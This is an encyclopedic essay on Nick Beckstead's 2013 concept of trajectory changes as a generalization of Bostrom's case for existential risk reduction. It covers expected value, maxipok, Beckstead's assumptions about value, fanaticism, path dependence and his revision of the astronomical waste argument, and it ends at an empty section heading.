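# Trajectory changes: Nick Beckstead's 2013 generalization of existential risk reduction

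## Existential risk as the priority before 2013

A trajectory change is a lasting shift in the path civilization follows over the very long run. The American philosopher Nick Beckstead made the idea central to his 2013 doctoral dissertation. He argued that nothing we can influence matters more than the course civilization takes over millions of years, and that preventing extinction is one of several ways to improve it. The idea belongs to longtermism, a family of views that treat effects on the far future as a main consideration, or the main one, in important decisions today.

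Beckstead generalized a position that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defended since the early 2000s. Bostrom argued that people who care impartially about humanity should prioritize reducing existential risk, which is roughly the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and directed it from 2005 to 2024, according to his *CV*. His argument combines a standard way of comparing uncertain outcomes with an estimate of how large the future could be.

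### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can fund either a clinic that will certainly save 10 lives or a research project with a 5 percent chance of saving 400 lives and a 95 percent chance of saving nobody. The expected value of the research is 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 0 = 20 lives. That is twice the expected value of the clinic, even though the research will probably save nobody.

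The same calculation applies to the survival of civilization. Let V be the value of the whole future if no catastrophe cuts it short, and assume a future lost to catastrophe is worth nothing. If the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent, the expected value of the future is 0.8V. An action that lowers the probability to 19 percent raises the expected value to 0.81V, a gain of 0.01V. The size of that gain depends on V, which Bostrom argued is enormous.

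### The astronomical waste argument

In *Astronomical Waste*, an article in the journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom (2003) began by observing that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people with good lives. Each year that passes before such a civilization spreads through space therefore loses the lives it could have supported in that year.

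Bostrom estimated the loss from delay for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and holds about 10¹³ stars. He used estimates from the technical literature that computers built around a single star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. If computers can run conscious minds, the supercluster could support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ of them at a time. At a century per life, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind, he gave a lower figure that counts only biological humans. With 10 billion of them around each star, delay still loses more than 10 trillion potential lives a second. He wrote that the exact numbers matter little so long as they are huge.

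Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than hastening space colonization. On the larger estimate, bringing colonization forward by one second would add 10²⁹ lives to history, far more than any ordinary charity could. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could cause or prevent a delay of only years or decades, so far more would be lost if colonization never happened than if it happened late. He calculated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A simple model gives a figure of that size. If the usable future lasts a billion years and produces value at a steady rate, 10 million years is one percent of it.

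The entry on astronomical waste at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, makes the comparison in proportions. The universe is roughly 10 billion years old, so its resources probably run down by no more than about one part in 10 billion a year. A decade's delay then wastes perhaps a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade costs a thousandth of it in expectation, which is a million times as much. New technologies also pose most of the risk, so hastening them changes the odds of survival, and that effect dwarfs whatever the haste saves. (Writers now often use "astronomical waste" for the loss that extinction would bring. In Bostrom's title it means the cost of delay.)

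Bostrom addressed his conclusion first to total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the sum of well-being in it, including the well-being of people whose existence depends on what we do. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be their "priority number one, two, three and four", and that they should choose safety wherever it conflicts with speed. He thought that many other people should at least agree about the size of the loss. A view that values friendship, noble character or beauty leads to the same result if it adds up value across people and gives later goods the same weight as earlier ones, though Bostrom allowed both conditions to be loosened somewhat.

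Bostrom drew more guarded conclusions for person-affecting views, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or are going to exist, and the absence of future generations is not a loss in itself. On such a view, extinction would deprive the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote of perhaps 40 years of life each on average, a loss in the same range as those from world poverty and disease. But people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from space colonization, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent. That chance gives them an astronomical stake of their own in avoiding catastrophe. It also gives them a reason to want fast progress, because they would miss those benefits if they died of old age first. Person-affecting utilitarians therefore have to balance safety against speed instead of adopting the total utilitarian's firm rule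 of safety before speed.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit had made a related comparison between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to find the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. According to Beckstead's summary of Parfit in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the greatest loss in extinction would be the trillions or more of potential lives and all of humanity's future achievements.

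### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Parfit's comparison concerns extinction, but Bostrom's concept is wider. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. His 2013 article "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" keeps both parts of the definition and specifies that the potential is for desirable future development. Since the definition concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would not by itself be an existential catastrophe if worthwhile successors carried on.

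The second half of the definition covers futures in which humanity, or something descended from it, survives in a ruined state. In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, three of which allow for survivors:

- Bangs are sudden extinctions, by accident or by design. An engineered virus or an all-out nuclear war might cause one.
- In a crunch, human life goes on but never reaches the far more capable "posthuman" condition that Bostrom hoped advanced technology would bring. Civilization might collapse, for example, after it had used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract, so that the survivors could not rebuild.
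- In a shriek, a posthuman civilization does arise, but it realizes only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom's examples include a stable, repressive world government and a superintelligent machine with faulty goals.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization evolves, slowly and irrevocably, until little or nothing of what we value remains. Competition might bring this about if it rewarded only those who spent nothing on play, art or other unproductive pursuits.

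He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability. Scenarios in which humanity survives but its future is ruined were therefore a serious part of the concept of existential risk from the start.

Under Bostrom's definition, the loss from an existential catastrophe must be both permanent and drastic. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom gave no threshold for "drastic", and he conceded that nobody can identify a shriek without first deciding what is desirable. Two people with identical forecasts could therefore disagree about whether a given future is an existential catastrophe or merely a disappointing one. Extinction raises this difficulty much less, which may help to explain why it dominates discussion of existential risk.

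Calculating an expected value also requires a probability, and there was little evidence for one. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that, in his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 percent. In his dissertation, Beckstead cites people who had studied the question carefully and put the chance of a civilization-destroying catastrophe in the next century above 10 percent, but he warns that such assessments involve subjectivity and selection bias. The argument does not need figures this high. Bostrom wrote that even a chance of about 1 percent would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake.

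### Maxipok

Near the end of the 2002 paper, Bostrom turned this reasoning into a rule he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He restated the rule in the 2013 article, saying that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" when we act "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole".

Both times, Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb. In 2002 he described it as at best a "prima facie suggestion", since morality has other aims besides preventing global disaster. He meant it to help people get their priorities straight. Existential risks cause no suffering at present, so working against them brings little emotional reward, and Bostrom worried that people would put their moral effort into projects that merely feel good. In the 2003 article he made a stronger claim than maxipok,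 but only to standard utilitarians. He told them that "maximize expected aggregate utility" simplifies to "minimize existential risk".

Bostrom distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, so the worst case always includes extinction. Maximin would therefore favor whatever is best on the assumption that the end is near, which he joked would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow. Under maxipok, the choice depends on how probable the disaster is. He also called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning that an outcome only has to clear a threshold. If two civilizations both survive with their potential largely intact, maxipok does not rank one above the other, even if one goes somewhat better. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) later criticized this feature in *Against Maxipok*.

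### Beckstead and the effective altruists in 2013

As early as 2007, a blogger, Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, interpreted Bostrom as arguing that philanthropy should go primarily to preventing disasters that would cause the extinction of intelligent life. His one-sentence summary omits disasters that intelligent life would survive but that would ruin its future.

By 2013, Bostrom's argument had a following among effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money and time. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, posted on 27 May, Beckstead (2013) wrote that these followers believed reducing existential risk should be the dominant priority and cited Bostrom's argument as their main reason. Many also believed that the best way to reduce the risk was to plan against specific catastrophes, and that the best donations went to charities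 working mainly on existential risk. As an example, Beckstead gave a comment by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Muehlhauser wrote that if existential catastrophe is plausible this century, many people would conclude on reflection that reducing the risk is the most valuable thing they can do, through either direct work or donations.

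Bostrom's estimates of how much is at stake do not imply that planning should target specific catastrophes. His 2002 recommendations included narrow measures, such as more money for tracking asteroids and a public watchdog for hazardous physics experiments, but also peace, international cooperation and cultivating traditions that help democracies prosper.

Beckstead belonged to this community. He studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota, then began a doctorate at Rutgers University. While there, according to the EA Forum's entry *Nick Beckstead*, he co-founded the first US chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. He pledged half of his after-tax income, until retirement, to organizations fighting global poverty. He wrote his dissertation under the ethicist Larry Temkin and submitted it in May 2013. Bostrom and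 Parfit were among those who had commented on his work. When Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him that July for *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, he had recently become a research fellow at Bostrom's institute. He had also been director of research for Giving What We Can, spent a summer as an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and joined the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

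Beckstead noticed that Bostrom had weighed existential risk reduction against faster progress and against help for people alive today, but not against other lasting changes to the course of civilization.

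## Beckstead's case that the far future matters most

Before he could compare lasting changes of different kinds, Beckstead had to show that the far future is important enough to outweigh more ordinary ways of doing good. He calls his reasoning the "rough future-shaping argument". In outline:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may survive that long, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
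3. Some actions open to humanity would, in expectation, shift the path our descendants follow by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
4. If the future has that much expected value and we can shift its path by that much, then what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best in expectation for the path over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years.
5. Therefore, that is what matters most.

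Even making the future one millionth better in expectation would count as "not ridiculously small." "Humanity" also includes worthwhile successors, as in Bostrom's definition.

Beckstead's conclusion concerns only how good or bad the consequences of our actions are for the world. He leaves open how much people today should sacrifice for later generations, and how the far future weighs against justice or special obligations. His phrase "from a global perspective" refers to priorities for the world as a whole, and the best course for a particular person could be quite different. He also does not want everyone to think about the far future all the time. A financial trader may earn more by following a few simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every transaction. Likewise, people who simply try to help those alive today may do more for future generations than people who aim to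 help future generations.

He also wrote, "I don't have great confidence in my thesis", explaining that the arguments for it are highly speculative. He hoped to persuade readers that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence. Soon after finishing the dissertation, he told Muehlhauser that even someone who mostly believes the thesis might have reason not to put too much effort into a single concern, because moral questions are so uncertain.

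### Four assumptions about value

To show that a long future would be valuable, Beckstead needs a way to value a future that nobody can describe in detail. He imagines a computer program that reads a complete history of the world, divides it into long periods of perhaps a century each, and scores how well things go in each period. The program then calculates the value of the whole history from the scores. The length of a period is arbitrary, which he accepts because he wants only an approximation. He says little about what makes a period go well, so people with different ideals can use the same method. The rest of the argument relies on four assumptions.

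**Additionality** is the principle that a period in which people live good lives in a decent society is better than a period in which nothing of value happens. Suppose an island could either support a contented village for the next hundred years or lie empty, with no effect on anyone elsewhere. Under Additionality, the century with the village is better.

**Period Independence** is the assumption that, by and large, the amount a period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods. A vaccination campaign that stops an epidemic today does the same amount of good whether people in the Bronze Age were healthy or sickly. The assumption allows for earlier periods to affect what happens in later ones, as the Bronze Age affected our lives. But it rules out the idea that the value of history depends on its "shape" across long periods. Some philosophers think the shape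 of an individual life matters in this way, so that a life that keeps improving is better than one with equally good moments in a declining order.

**Temporal Impartiality** holds that the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs. Beckstead borrows an example from Parfit in which someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later and suffers the same injury. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the earlier injury would count as more than a hundred times as bad. Some economists defend discounting by arguing that we would otherwise have to spend far too much on future generations. Beckstead replies that this is a reason to limit how much morality can demand of us, but does not make the later injury less bad. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, also relies on the claim that the moral importance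 of an event does not depend on its date.

**Risk Neutrality** holds that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value, so a 5 percent chance of saving 400 lives is worth as much as saving 20 for certain. Beckstead needs this assumption because any single project will probably do very little for civilization's long-term future.

Given all four assumptions, the value of history is roughly the sum of the values of its periods, and a future of steady quality has value in proportion to its length. Total utilitarians would accept this, but others can too. Beckstead denies that his assumptions lead to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. The assumptions do not settle whether a period full of such barely worthwhile lives is good at all. *The Case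 for Strong Longtermism* (2021) describes his starting points as somewhat broader than Bostrom's total utilitarianism, and argues for a similar conclusion from a much broader set of views.

### Ten billion expected years

Earth should remain habitable for about another billion years. Beckstead does not predict that our descendants will last that long, but he thinks nobody knows enough about the future to put the chance below 1 percent or above 99 percent. He uses 1 percent to be conservative. Descendants who did last a billion years would have had all that time to develop the technology to settle other star systems, and some stars will burn for as much as 100 trillion years. Settlements around many stars would also be hard to destroy all at once. He therefore puts the chance of lasting 100 trillion years, given survival for the first billion, at no less than 1 percent as well. The expected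 length of the future is then at least

0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

That is 100 million centuries. If they go at least as well on average as the past century, the future is worth at least 100 million times as much as everything that happened in that century.

If humanity reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million, the probability of reaching each later year rises by about the same amount, because our descendants can reach those years only if we avoid extinction now. The expected gain is 10 billion ÷ 1 million = 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. Beckstead compares this with the proximate benefits of doing good, which are fairly short-run and predictable, such as curing a child's blindness. A dramatic worldwide success might make the present century go twice as well as it otherwise would. That would add one century's worth of value, a hundredth of the gain from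 the reduction in risk.

Like Bostrom, Beckstead ranks risk reduction above speeding up development, which moves the world along the same path sooner. He thinks faster development could realistically gain us decades at best, compared with 10,000 expected years from reducing risk. Both comparisons leave out ripple effects, including any effect of faster progress on existential risk. The same arithmetic applies to any other lasting change that makes the whole future a millionth better, so Beckstead extends the argument from existential risk to trajectory changes in general.

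Beckstead thinks humanity could reduce the risk by one in a million. He notes that governments have already cut nuclear arsenals, tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth and set up disease surveillance, and that they could do more of each. He does not estimate how much most of these efforts reduce the risk. Asteroid tracking alone would probably reduce it by less than one in a million. He cites an estimate that a 10-kilometer asteroid has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth in a given century, and such an impact might not kill everyone.

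The results also depend heavily on space settlement. If our descendants could never leave Earth, a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years would give only 10 million expected years. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk would then add 10 years, a tenth of the benefit of doubling the value of this century. Later critics add that continuing risk would make the expected future much shorter than 10 billion years. Beckstead told Muehlhauser that he could have defended the claim about humanity's potential impact more thoroughly, but feared philosophers would complain that it "isn't philosophy". He also said that his argument would work without an extremely long future if there were a very large number of successors, who might be computer emulations of human brains or other AIs.

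### Why he discounts intuition

Few people feel that the far future is a hundred million times as important as the last century. Beckstead thinks that known biases would lead us to undervalue it even if his argument were sound. In a 1997 experiment he cites, participants chose between two programs that would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera. They preferred the program in a camp of 11,000 people to the one in a camp of 250,000. People who judge by proportions may have little feeling for the difference between a billion years and a trillion.

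Beckstead concludes that a few counterexamples should not rule out a moral theory, because every theory about future populations has some. He prefers to test rival theories on many cases and see which has the fewest and least serious problems. This method still relies on intuitions about those cases. He later told Muehlhauser that his chapter on method had been unbalanced because it described how intuition fails but not how attempts to correct it fail. He rarely thought moral philosophers improved on common sense when they departed from it, and he compared using theory to correct intuition to patching software one doesn't understand.

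### People who might never exist

Someone with a strict person-affecting view would reject Additionality. They would hold that the interests of "extra" people, such as those whose existence depends on our choice, do not matter. For example, they would say that nobody is worse off if a couple decides against having a child who would have been happy.

Beckstead replies that this reasoning also leads to implausible conclusions. If existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, it cannot be worse either, so it would not be bad to create a child who would live for only a few years, in pain that no one could relieve. Defenders of person-affecting views usually avoid that result by adopting an asymmetry, on which miserable lives count against an outcome but happy lives do not count in its favor. This asymmetry implies that a future in which nearly everyone flourishes but a few people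 have lives not worth living is worse than a future with nobody in it. Strict person-affecting views also imply that nothing of value would be lost if everyone alive agreed to have no children and became slightly better off as a result. Beckstead finds these implications about extinction the least plausible.

Moderate person-affecting views give extra people some weight, but less than other people. With a high weight, these views have much the same implications as Beckstead's own. To show the problem with a low weight, he imagines a mother choosing between two prospects for a future child. The first is a neutral life. The second is a 95 percent chance of a flourishing life worth 100 units and a 5 percent chance of a bad life worth −100. If happiness counts at 5 percent and misery counts in full, the gamble is worth 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25, so the mother should choose the neutral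 life, which Beckstead thinks is clearly the wrong answer.

Beckstead's argument can hold even if some moderate view is correct. He says that shaping the far future would still be very important if extra people counted for only 1 percent as much as others. On his own numbers, however, it would then have no advantage over proximate benefits. The 100 centuries gained from a one-in-a-million reduction in risk would be worth one century, the same as making this century go twice as well. But he chose those numbers to be conservative, and a larger reduction in risk would restore the advantage.

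Beckstead's position has problems too. Suppose a philanthropist can either restore sight to ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. The children would have sight along with everything else that makes a life good, so Beckstead cannot easily deny that paying the couples is better. He admits that this conclusion is implausible but finds it easier to accept than indifference to extinction.

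### Whether good periods lose their value

Beckstead calls Period Independence the most important of his assumptions about value. Someone might reject it because they think further good periods matter less once humanity has flourished for long enough. On a diminishing value model, each additional period adds less than the one before but the total has no upper limit, while a capped model sets a maximum total. If humanity came close to that maximum after 100 million years, the next 100 trillion years would add almost nothing, and preventing extinction would lose most of its advantage over helping people today.

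His main reply is a case he calls Our Surprising History. World leaders commission a cost-benefit analysis of a system for deflecting asteroids and decide that it is well worth building, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people from a region of spacetime we can no longer reach planted life on Earth. There were a great many of these people, and they had wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that the system matters much less than they had thought, because the universe has already contained so much value.

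That seems unreasonable, because nothing the leaders have learned changes what an asteroid would do to us or our descendants. Yet a capped or diminishing value model can imply that the leaders are right. A defender of these models could respond by counting only events we can affect. Beckstead objects that this ranks some worlds wrongly. If a small region were within our reach and a much larger one beyond it, it would be better for the larger region to be happy and the smaller one miserable than the other way round, but a theory that ignored everything beyond our reach would rank them the opposite way. The defender could instead ignore events beyond our reach only when choosing what to do, and still count them when ranking worlds. But then acting for the best would no longer mean choosing the action with the best overall outcome.

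Some cases favor the rival models. Suppose the Sun is about to make Earth uninhabitable after a billion years of civilization, and our descendants can settle one more planet for another billion. Now suppose they get the same chance after 100 trillion years spread across the galaxy. Settling the planet seems far more important in the first case, but under Period Independence it is equally important in both. Beckstead told Muehlhauser he found the diminishing value answer intuitively attractive. He suspects it reflects the same bias seen in the refugee experiment, since the extra billion years would double the length of civilization in the first case and extend it by one part in 100,000 in the second. In the dissertation he allows that establishing this would take more tests.

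Beckstead's argument can survive some departures from Period Independence. If the value of an additional period eventually fell to 10 percent of its original level and stayed there, the far future would still matter most. Only a cap or a very steep decline that took effect fairly early in humanity's possible future would overturn his conclusion. But he needs Period Independence, or something close to it, to turn 10 billion expected years into a correspondingly large amount of value. Additionality, by comparison, can be weakened considerably before the argument fails.

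### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Period Independence also creates the problem that Beckstead could not solve. If every good period adds the same amount of value and history could contain any number of periods, there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be. Combined with Risk Neutrality, this means a tiny chance of a long enough future is better than a near-certainty of something excellent.

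He illustrates the difficulty with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket that gives a 99.99 percent chance of one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives about a 99.98 percent chance of 10 years, then one that gives about a 99.97 percent chance of 100 years, and so on, each time multiplying the prize by ten and barely reducing the chance of winning. Refusing any of these exchanges seems far too timid. But someone who accepted 100,000 of them would have only about 1 chance in 22,000 of living past that day, which seems reckless. The only way to avoid both conclusions is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

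Recklessness leads to what Beckstead calls fanaticism, the view that any chance, however small, of an infinitely good outcome is better than any finite good. A reckless person who is certain to live a million happy years would trade them for any small probability of a much longer finite life, provided that life is long enough. Living forever is better still, so the person must prefer even the smallest chance of living forever to the certain million years. A fanatic's decisions would, in principle, depend on far-fetched possibilities of infinite value.

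One way to avoid this is to limit how good or bad outcomes can be, but that also has strange results. Suppose that 10 trillion people suffering for a year is close to the worst possible outcome. One coin toss gives that outcome on heads and one enjoyable day for one person on tails. A second gives 10⁸⁰ people suffering for a year on heads and two enjoyable days for one person on tails. Someone who accepts the limit has to prefer the second toss, because the additional suffering hardly counts. Limits on value also conflict with Period Independence, which brings back the problem in Our Surprising History.

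Beckstead admits he has no solution. He recommends that we keep using principles we know to be inconsistent, applying each where it gives sensible results, as physicists do with general relativity and quantum mechanics. For finite outcomes, that means keeping the four assumptions. He would also assume that whatever is best for the far future gives the best chance of infinite value, since later generations would be much better at finding and achieving it, if it is possible. If that assumption turned out to be false, he would use limits on value when comparing infinite outcomes with finite ones.

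He also advises ignoring extremely far-fetched chances of enormous finite value. But he doesn't say how improbable a chance must be to count as too far-fetched, so readers have to judge whether a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction is more like a sensible precaution or more like the devil's later tickets, which are too far-fetched to accept.

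## Trajectory changes, and extinction as one case of them

On Beckstead's figures, extinction matters so much because it would remove the value of every later century. A lasting improvement in how people live would also affect all those centuries, by adding some value to each. Beckstead wanted a concept that covered both so that he could compare them. He introduced this concept, trajectory change, in his dissertation and used it again in the May 2013 post, where he proposed a change to Bostrom's argument.

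### The development trajectory

The world's development trajectory is a rough summary of how the future will unfold. It includes how rich and happy people are, what technologies they have, how far science and culture have developed, and how well things are going overall. Beckstead suggests picturing it as a collection of graphs, each plotting one of these quantities over time. One graph might show average wealth over the next billion years, and another average happiness.

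The most important graph for comparing futures shows how well things are going overall over time. If the value of history is roughly the sum of the values of its periods, the area under this graph is roughly that value. Extinction would bring the line down to zero and keep it there. A stable tyranny might keep it slightly above zero, or below zero if most lives were miserable. A small, lasting improvement in social norms would raise the line slightly from then on.

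Nobody knows what these graphs look like, and there may be no single correct set. Beckstead says in a footnote that if the future is not determined, he should really speak of a probability distribution over possible trajectories, but he uses "trajectory" because the longer phrase would be cumbersome. In practice, changing the trajectory usually means changing the odds. Astronomers who track asteroids slightly reduce the chance that the line will drop to zero, but they will probably never know whether it would have dropped without them.

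### Three kinds of benefit

Beckstead sorts the benefits of a good action into three kinds. Suppose a doctor saves a child's life. The proximate benefit is mainly the life the child goes on to have. The child may also grow up to make the country's economy develop very slightly faster, or to lead to an invention sooner, which are benefits from speeding up development. The child may also do something that alters the course of civilization, which would be a trajectory change.

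Speeding up development also changes the graphs, because the world reaches each level of wealth or technology earlier, but it still passes through the same levels in the same order. Suppose medicine will reach its highest possible standard in the year 3000 and stay there. A discovery that moves that date to 2999 gives people better medicine for one year. If some lasting feature of society would have kept a tenth of the population from ever receiving that medicine, removing that feature would help people in every year after 3000.

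Trajectory changes can be large or small. Beckstead calls the prevention of an existential catastrophe an extreme example. His much smaller example is the destruction of a dolphin species that people really loved. Life would go on much as before, but nobody would ever see those dolphins again. A trajectory change in this wide sense therefore has to last, but it doesn't have to be important.

The categories classify benefits, so a single action can bring all three kinds. If faster development shortened a period in which nuclear war was likely, it would also change the trajectory by making extinction less probable. Beckstead suggests that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might reduce existential risk. He thinks it could also bring lasting improvements to private norms, political systems and other traditions, whether or not the teaching affected that risk.

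### Path dependence and historical contingency

Beckstead borrows the idea of path dependence from the social sciences to explain how a small event could have such lasting effects. A feature of the world is path dependent if it could easily have been different, past events settled it, and changing it now would be hard or impossible.

Beckstead's standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Manufacturers could have arranged the letters in many other ways, but this layout happened to suit typewriters. Many people then learned it, and because it is convenient for everyone to use the same layout, each typist now has a reason to stay with QWERTY even if a different one would have been better. Beckstead also quotes the political scientist Paul Pierson, who argued that politics often works this way. On Pierson's account, small or accidental events can have large consequences, and some courses of action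 are almost impossible to reverse once a society has begun them.

Beckstead is interested in effects that last far longer than the usual examples of path dependence, and he wants to separate events that made a lasting difference from those that only hastened what would have happened anyway. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have later. Electric light has lasted, but Edison provided it sooner, so the most obvious benefits of his work were proximate benefits and faster development. Beckstead thinks something similar is probably true of the printing press, the computer and the wheelbarrow.

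He contrasts these inventions with historical contingencies, events that might well not have happened and that nothing equivalent would have replaced. He gives the rise of Christianity as an example. Christian morality still influences the world, and it was not inevitable that a dominant religion would teach exactly those moral ideas in those ways. Beckstead therefore counts the death of Jesus and the writing of Paul's letters as trajectory changes. He also mentions the writings of Karl Marx.

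A particular group of men wrote the US Constitution, and they could easily have written a different document. It now shapes government policy, including the procedure for changing the Constitution, and its legal and historical setting makes major changes difficult. Beckstead therefore describes the change it made as "somewhat self-reinforcing".

These examples suggest that an event changes the trajectory only if it makes a difference that would not have come about anyway and that lasts. The first condition rules out most of what Edison did, and the second rules out countless accidents whose effects disappear within a few years. History can provide good evidence for the first condition but much less for the second. Christianity is about 2,000 years old and the Constitution less than 250, while Beckstead's argument concerns millions of years or more. Both show that the effects of contingent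 choices can outlast the people who made them, but we can only guess whether either will still matter in a million years.

### Why people might not repair a bad change

One objection is that future people will probably know more than we do and have better technology, so they should be able to fix most of the problems we leave them. Vance (2013) raised it in a comment on the day Beckstead's post appeared, arguing that posthumans would be far smarter than us and could change anything they disliked about their society, whereas "extinction can obviously never be undone".

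Beckstead accepts this as a general rule. If we could fix some future problem now, it is reasonable to assume that people at the time could fix it too. But he gives two reasons why they might not:

- Their values or social norms might have changed, so that they no longer see it as a problem. People who had stopped caring about animals, for instance, would have no reason to reverse laws that allowed cruelty to them.
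- A standard or convention might have become so entrenched that replacing it would cost more than it was worth, even if everyone agreed that another would have been better.

Vance also set a harder test, which was to name a change that people today could influence at least as predictably as existential risk. The change had to destroy a significant amount of value but fall short of an existential catastrophe, and a future society had to be unable to reverse it even with good reason to do so. Beckstead first replied that he had been recommending general improvements, not attempts to target particular changes. He later apologized for answering defensively. He agreed that people with roughly the right values would find and repair most flaws in their civilization, and that the details of most standards would very plausibly stop mattering in the long run.

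He then offered some tentative examples. Early in a space-faring civilization, people might divide up resources according to wealth. If those who wanted to use them well were poorer, a smaller share would go to good purposes from then on. A constitution might unfairly favor some groups and never be amended because doing so required a large supermajority. Engineers might adopt a slightly inferior type of hardware or software that later became too expensive to replace, much as the United States may have done with its customary units of measurement. He thought an inferior technical standard could reduce the future's value by only an extremely small fraction, though there might be many such standards.

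The constitutional example shows most clearly how a flaw could last even though many people wanted to correct it. The resource example depends partly on some people having bad values, as Beckstead acknowledged, and the technical standard does very little harm. None of the examples clearly meets Vance's last condition, because Beckstead did not identify anything people could do in 2013 that would predictably influence how a space-faring civilization allocated resources or wrote its constitution.

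### A millionth of the future

If some changes last, even very small ones could be extremely valuable. Beckstead points out that reducing existential risk is only one way to raise the expected value of the whole future by some fraction.

On his estimate of 10 billion expected years, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction adds 10,000 years. Now suppose that people improve some social norm instead. The improvement does not make civilization last any longer, but it makes every future year one millionth better. The gain is

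10,000,000,000 years × 0.000001 = 10,000 years' worth of value.

On the graph of how well things are going, reducing the risk of extinction makes the line longer in expectation and improving the norm makes it higher, but both add the same area under it. People living under the better norm probably wouldn't notice the difference, since a millionth of an 80-year life is about 42 minutes.

The two gains differ slightly, because improving the future has no value if extinction happens first. Let *r* be the probability of extinction and *V* the value of the future if we avoid it, and assume extinction has a value of zero. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *r*)*V*. Reducing *r* by one in a million adds 0.000001*V*, while making a surviving future one millionth better adds 0.000001 × (1 − *r*)*V*. The second gain is 99 percent of the first if the risk is 1 percent, and 80 percent if the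 risk is 20 percent. These differences are minor given how little is known about how effective either kind of effort would be.

How long the improvement lasts matters much more. If a reform made life 1 percent better for 1,000 years and then faded, it would add 10 years' worth of value, a thousandth of the gain from the tiny permanent change. But nobody has to be sure a change will be permanent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of making the whole future a thousandth better also has an expected value of 10,000 years.

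### The gap in the astronomical waste argument

In the post, *A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument*, Beckstead sets out Bostrom's reasoning in six steps:

1. Humanity's future influence has an astronomically large expected size.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is also astronomically great.
3. If the future has that much expected value, maximizing humanity's long-term potential matters most.
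4. Some of our actions can be expected to reduce existential risk by amounts that are not ridiculously small.
5. If maximizing humanity's potential matters most, and some actions reduce existential risk by that much, then the best course of action depends primarily on how our actions reduce existential risk.
6. Therefore, the best course of action depends primarily on how our actions reduce existential risk.

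Beckstead questions step 5. The first four steps establish that the future is extremely valuable and that we can protect it to some extent, but not that protecting it from existential catastrophe is the best way to increase its value. Beckstead finds it plausible that reducing existential risk does more good than faster development or proximate benefits, but Bostrom had not compared it with other trajectory changes.

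Beckstead therefore replaces the last three steps:

- 4′. Some of our actions can be expected to change the development trajectory by amounts that are not ridiculously small.
- 5′. If maximizing humanity's potential matters most, and some actions change the trajectory by that much, then the best course of action depends primarily on how our actions change the trajectory.
- 6′. Therefore, the best course of action depends primarily on how our actions change the trajectory.

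Beckstead calls the new conclusion "strictly more plausible" than the old one, "though it is less focused". Because preventing an existential catastrophe is a trajectory change, step 4′ is true whenever step 4 is. People can accept the new conclusion whether they think existential risk is by far the most important influence on the trajectory or think values or institutions matter just as much.

The dissertation gives another reason for choosing the wider category. Beckstead thinks that proximate benefits, faster development and trajectory changes cover the most important ways of affecting the far future. He has already argued that reducing existential risk, which is one type of trajectory change, is more important than proximate benefits or faster development, so the best opportunities must be trajectory changes of some type. Some trajectory changes, such as preventing the loss of the dolphins,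 may well be no more important than some ordinary good deeds.

#### Bigger problems and better uses of effort

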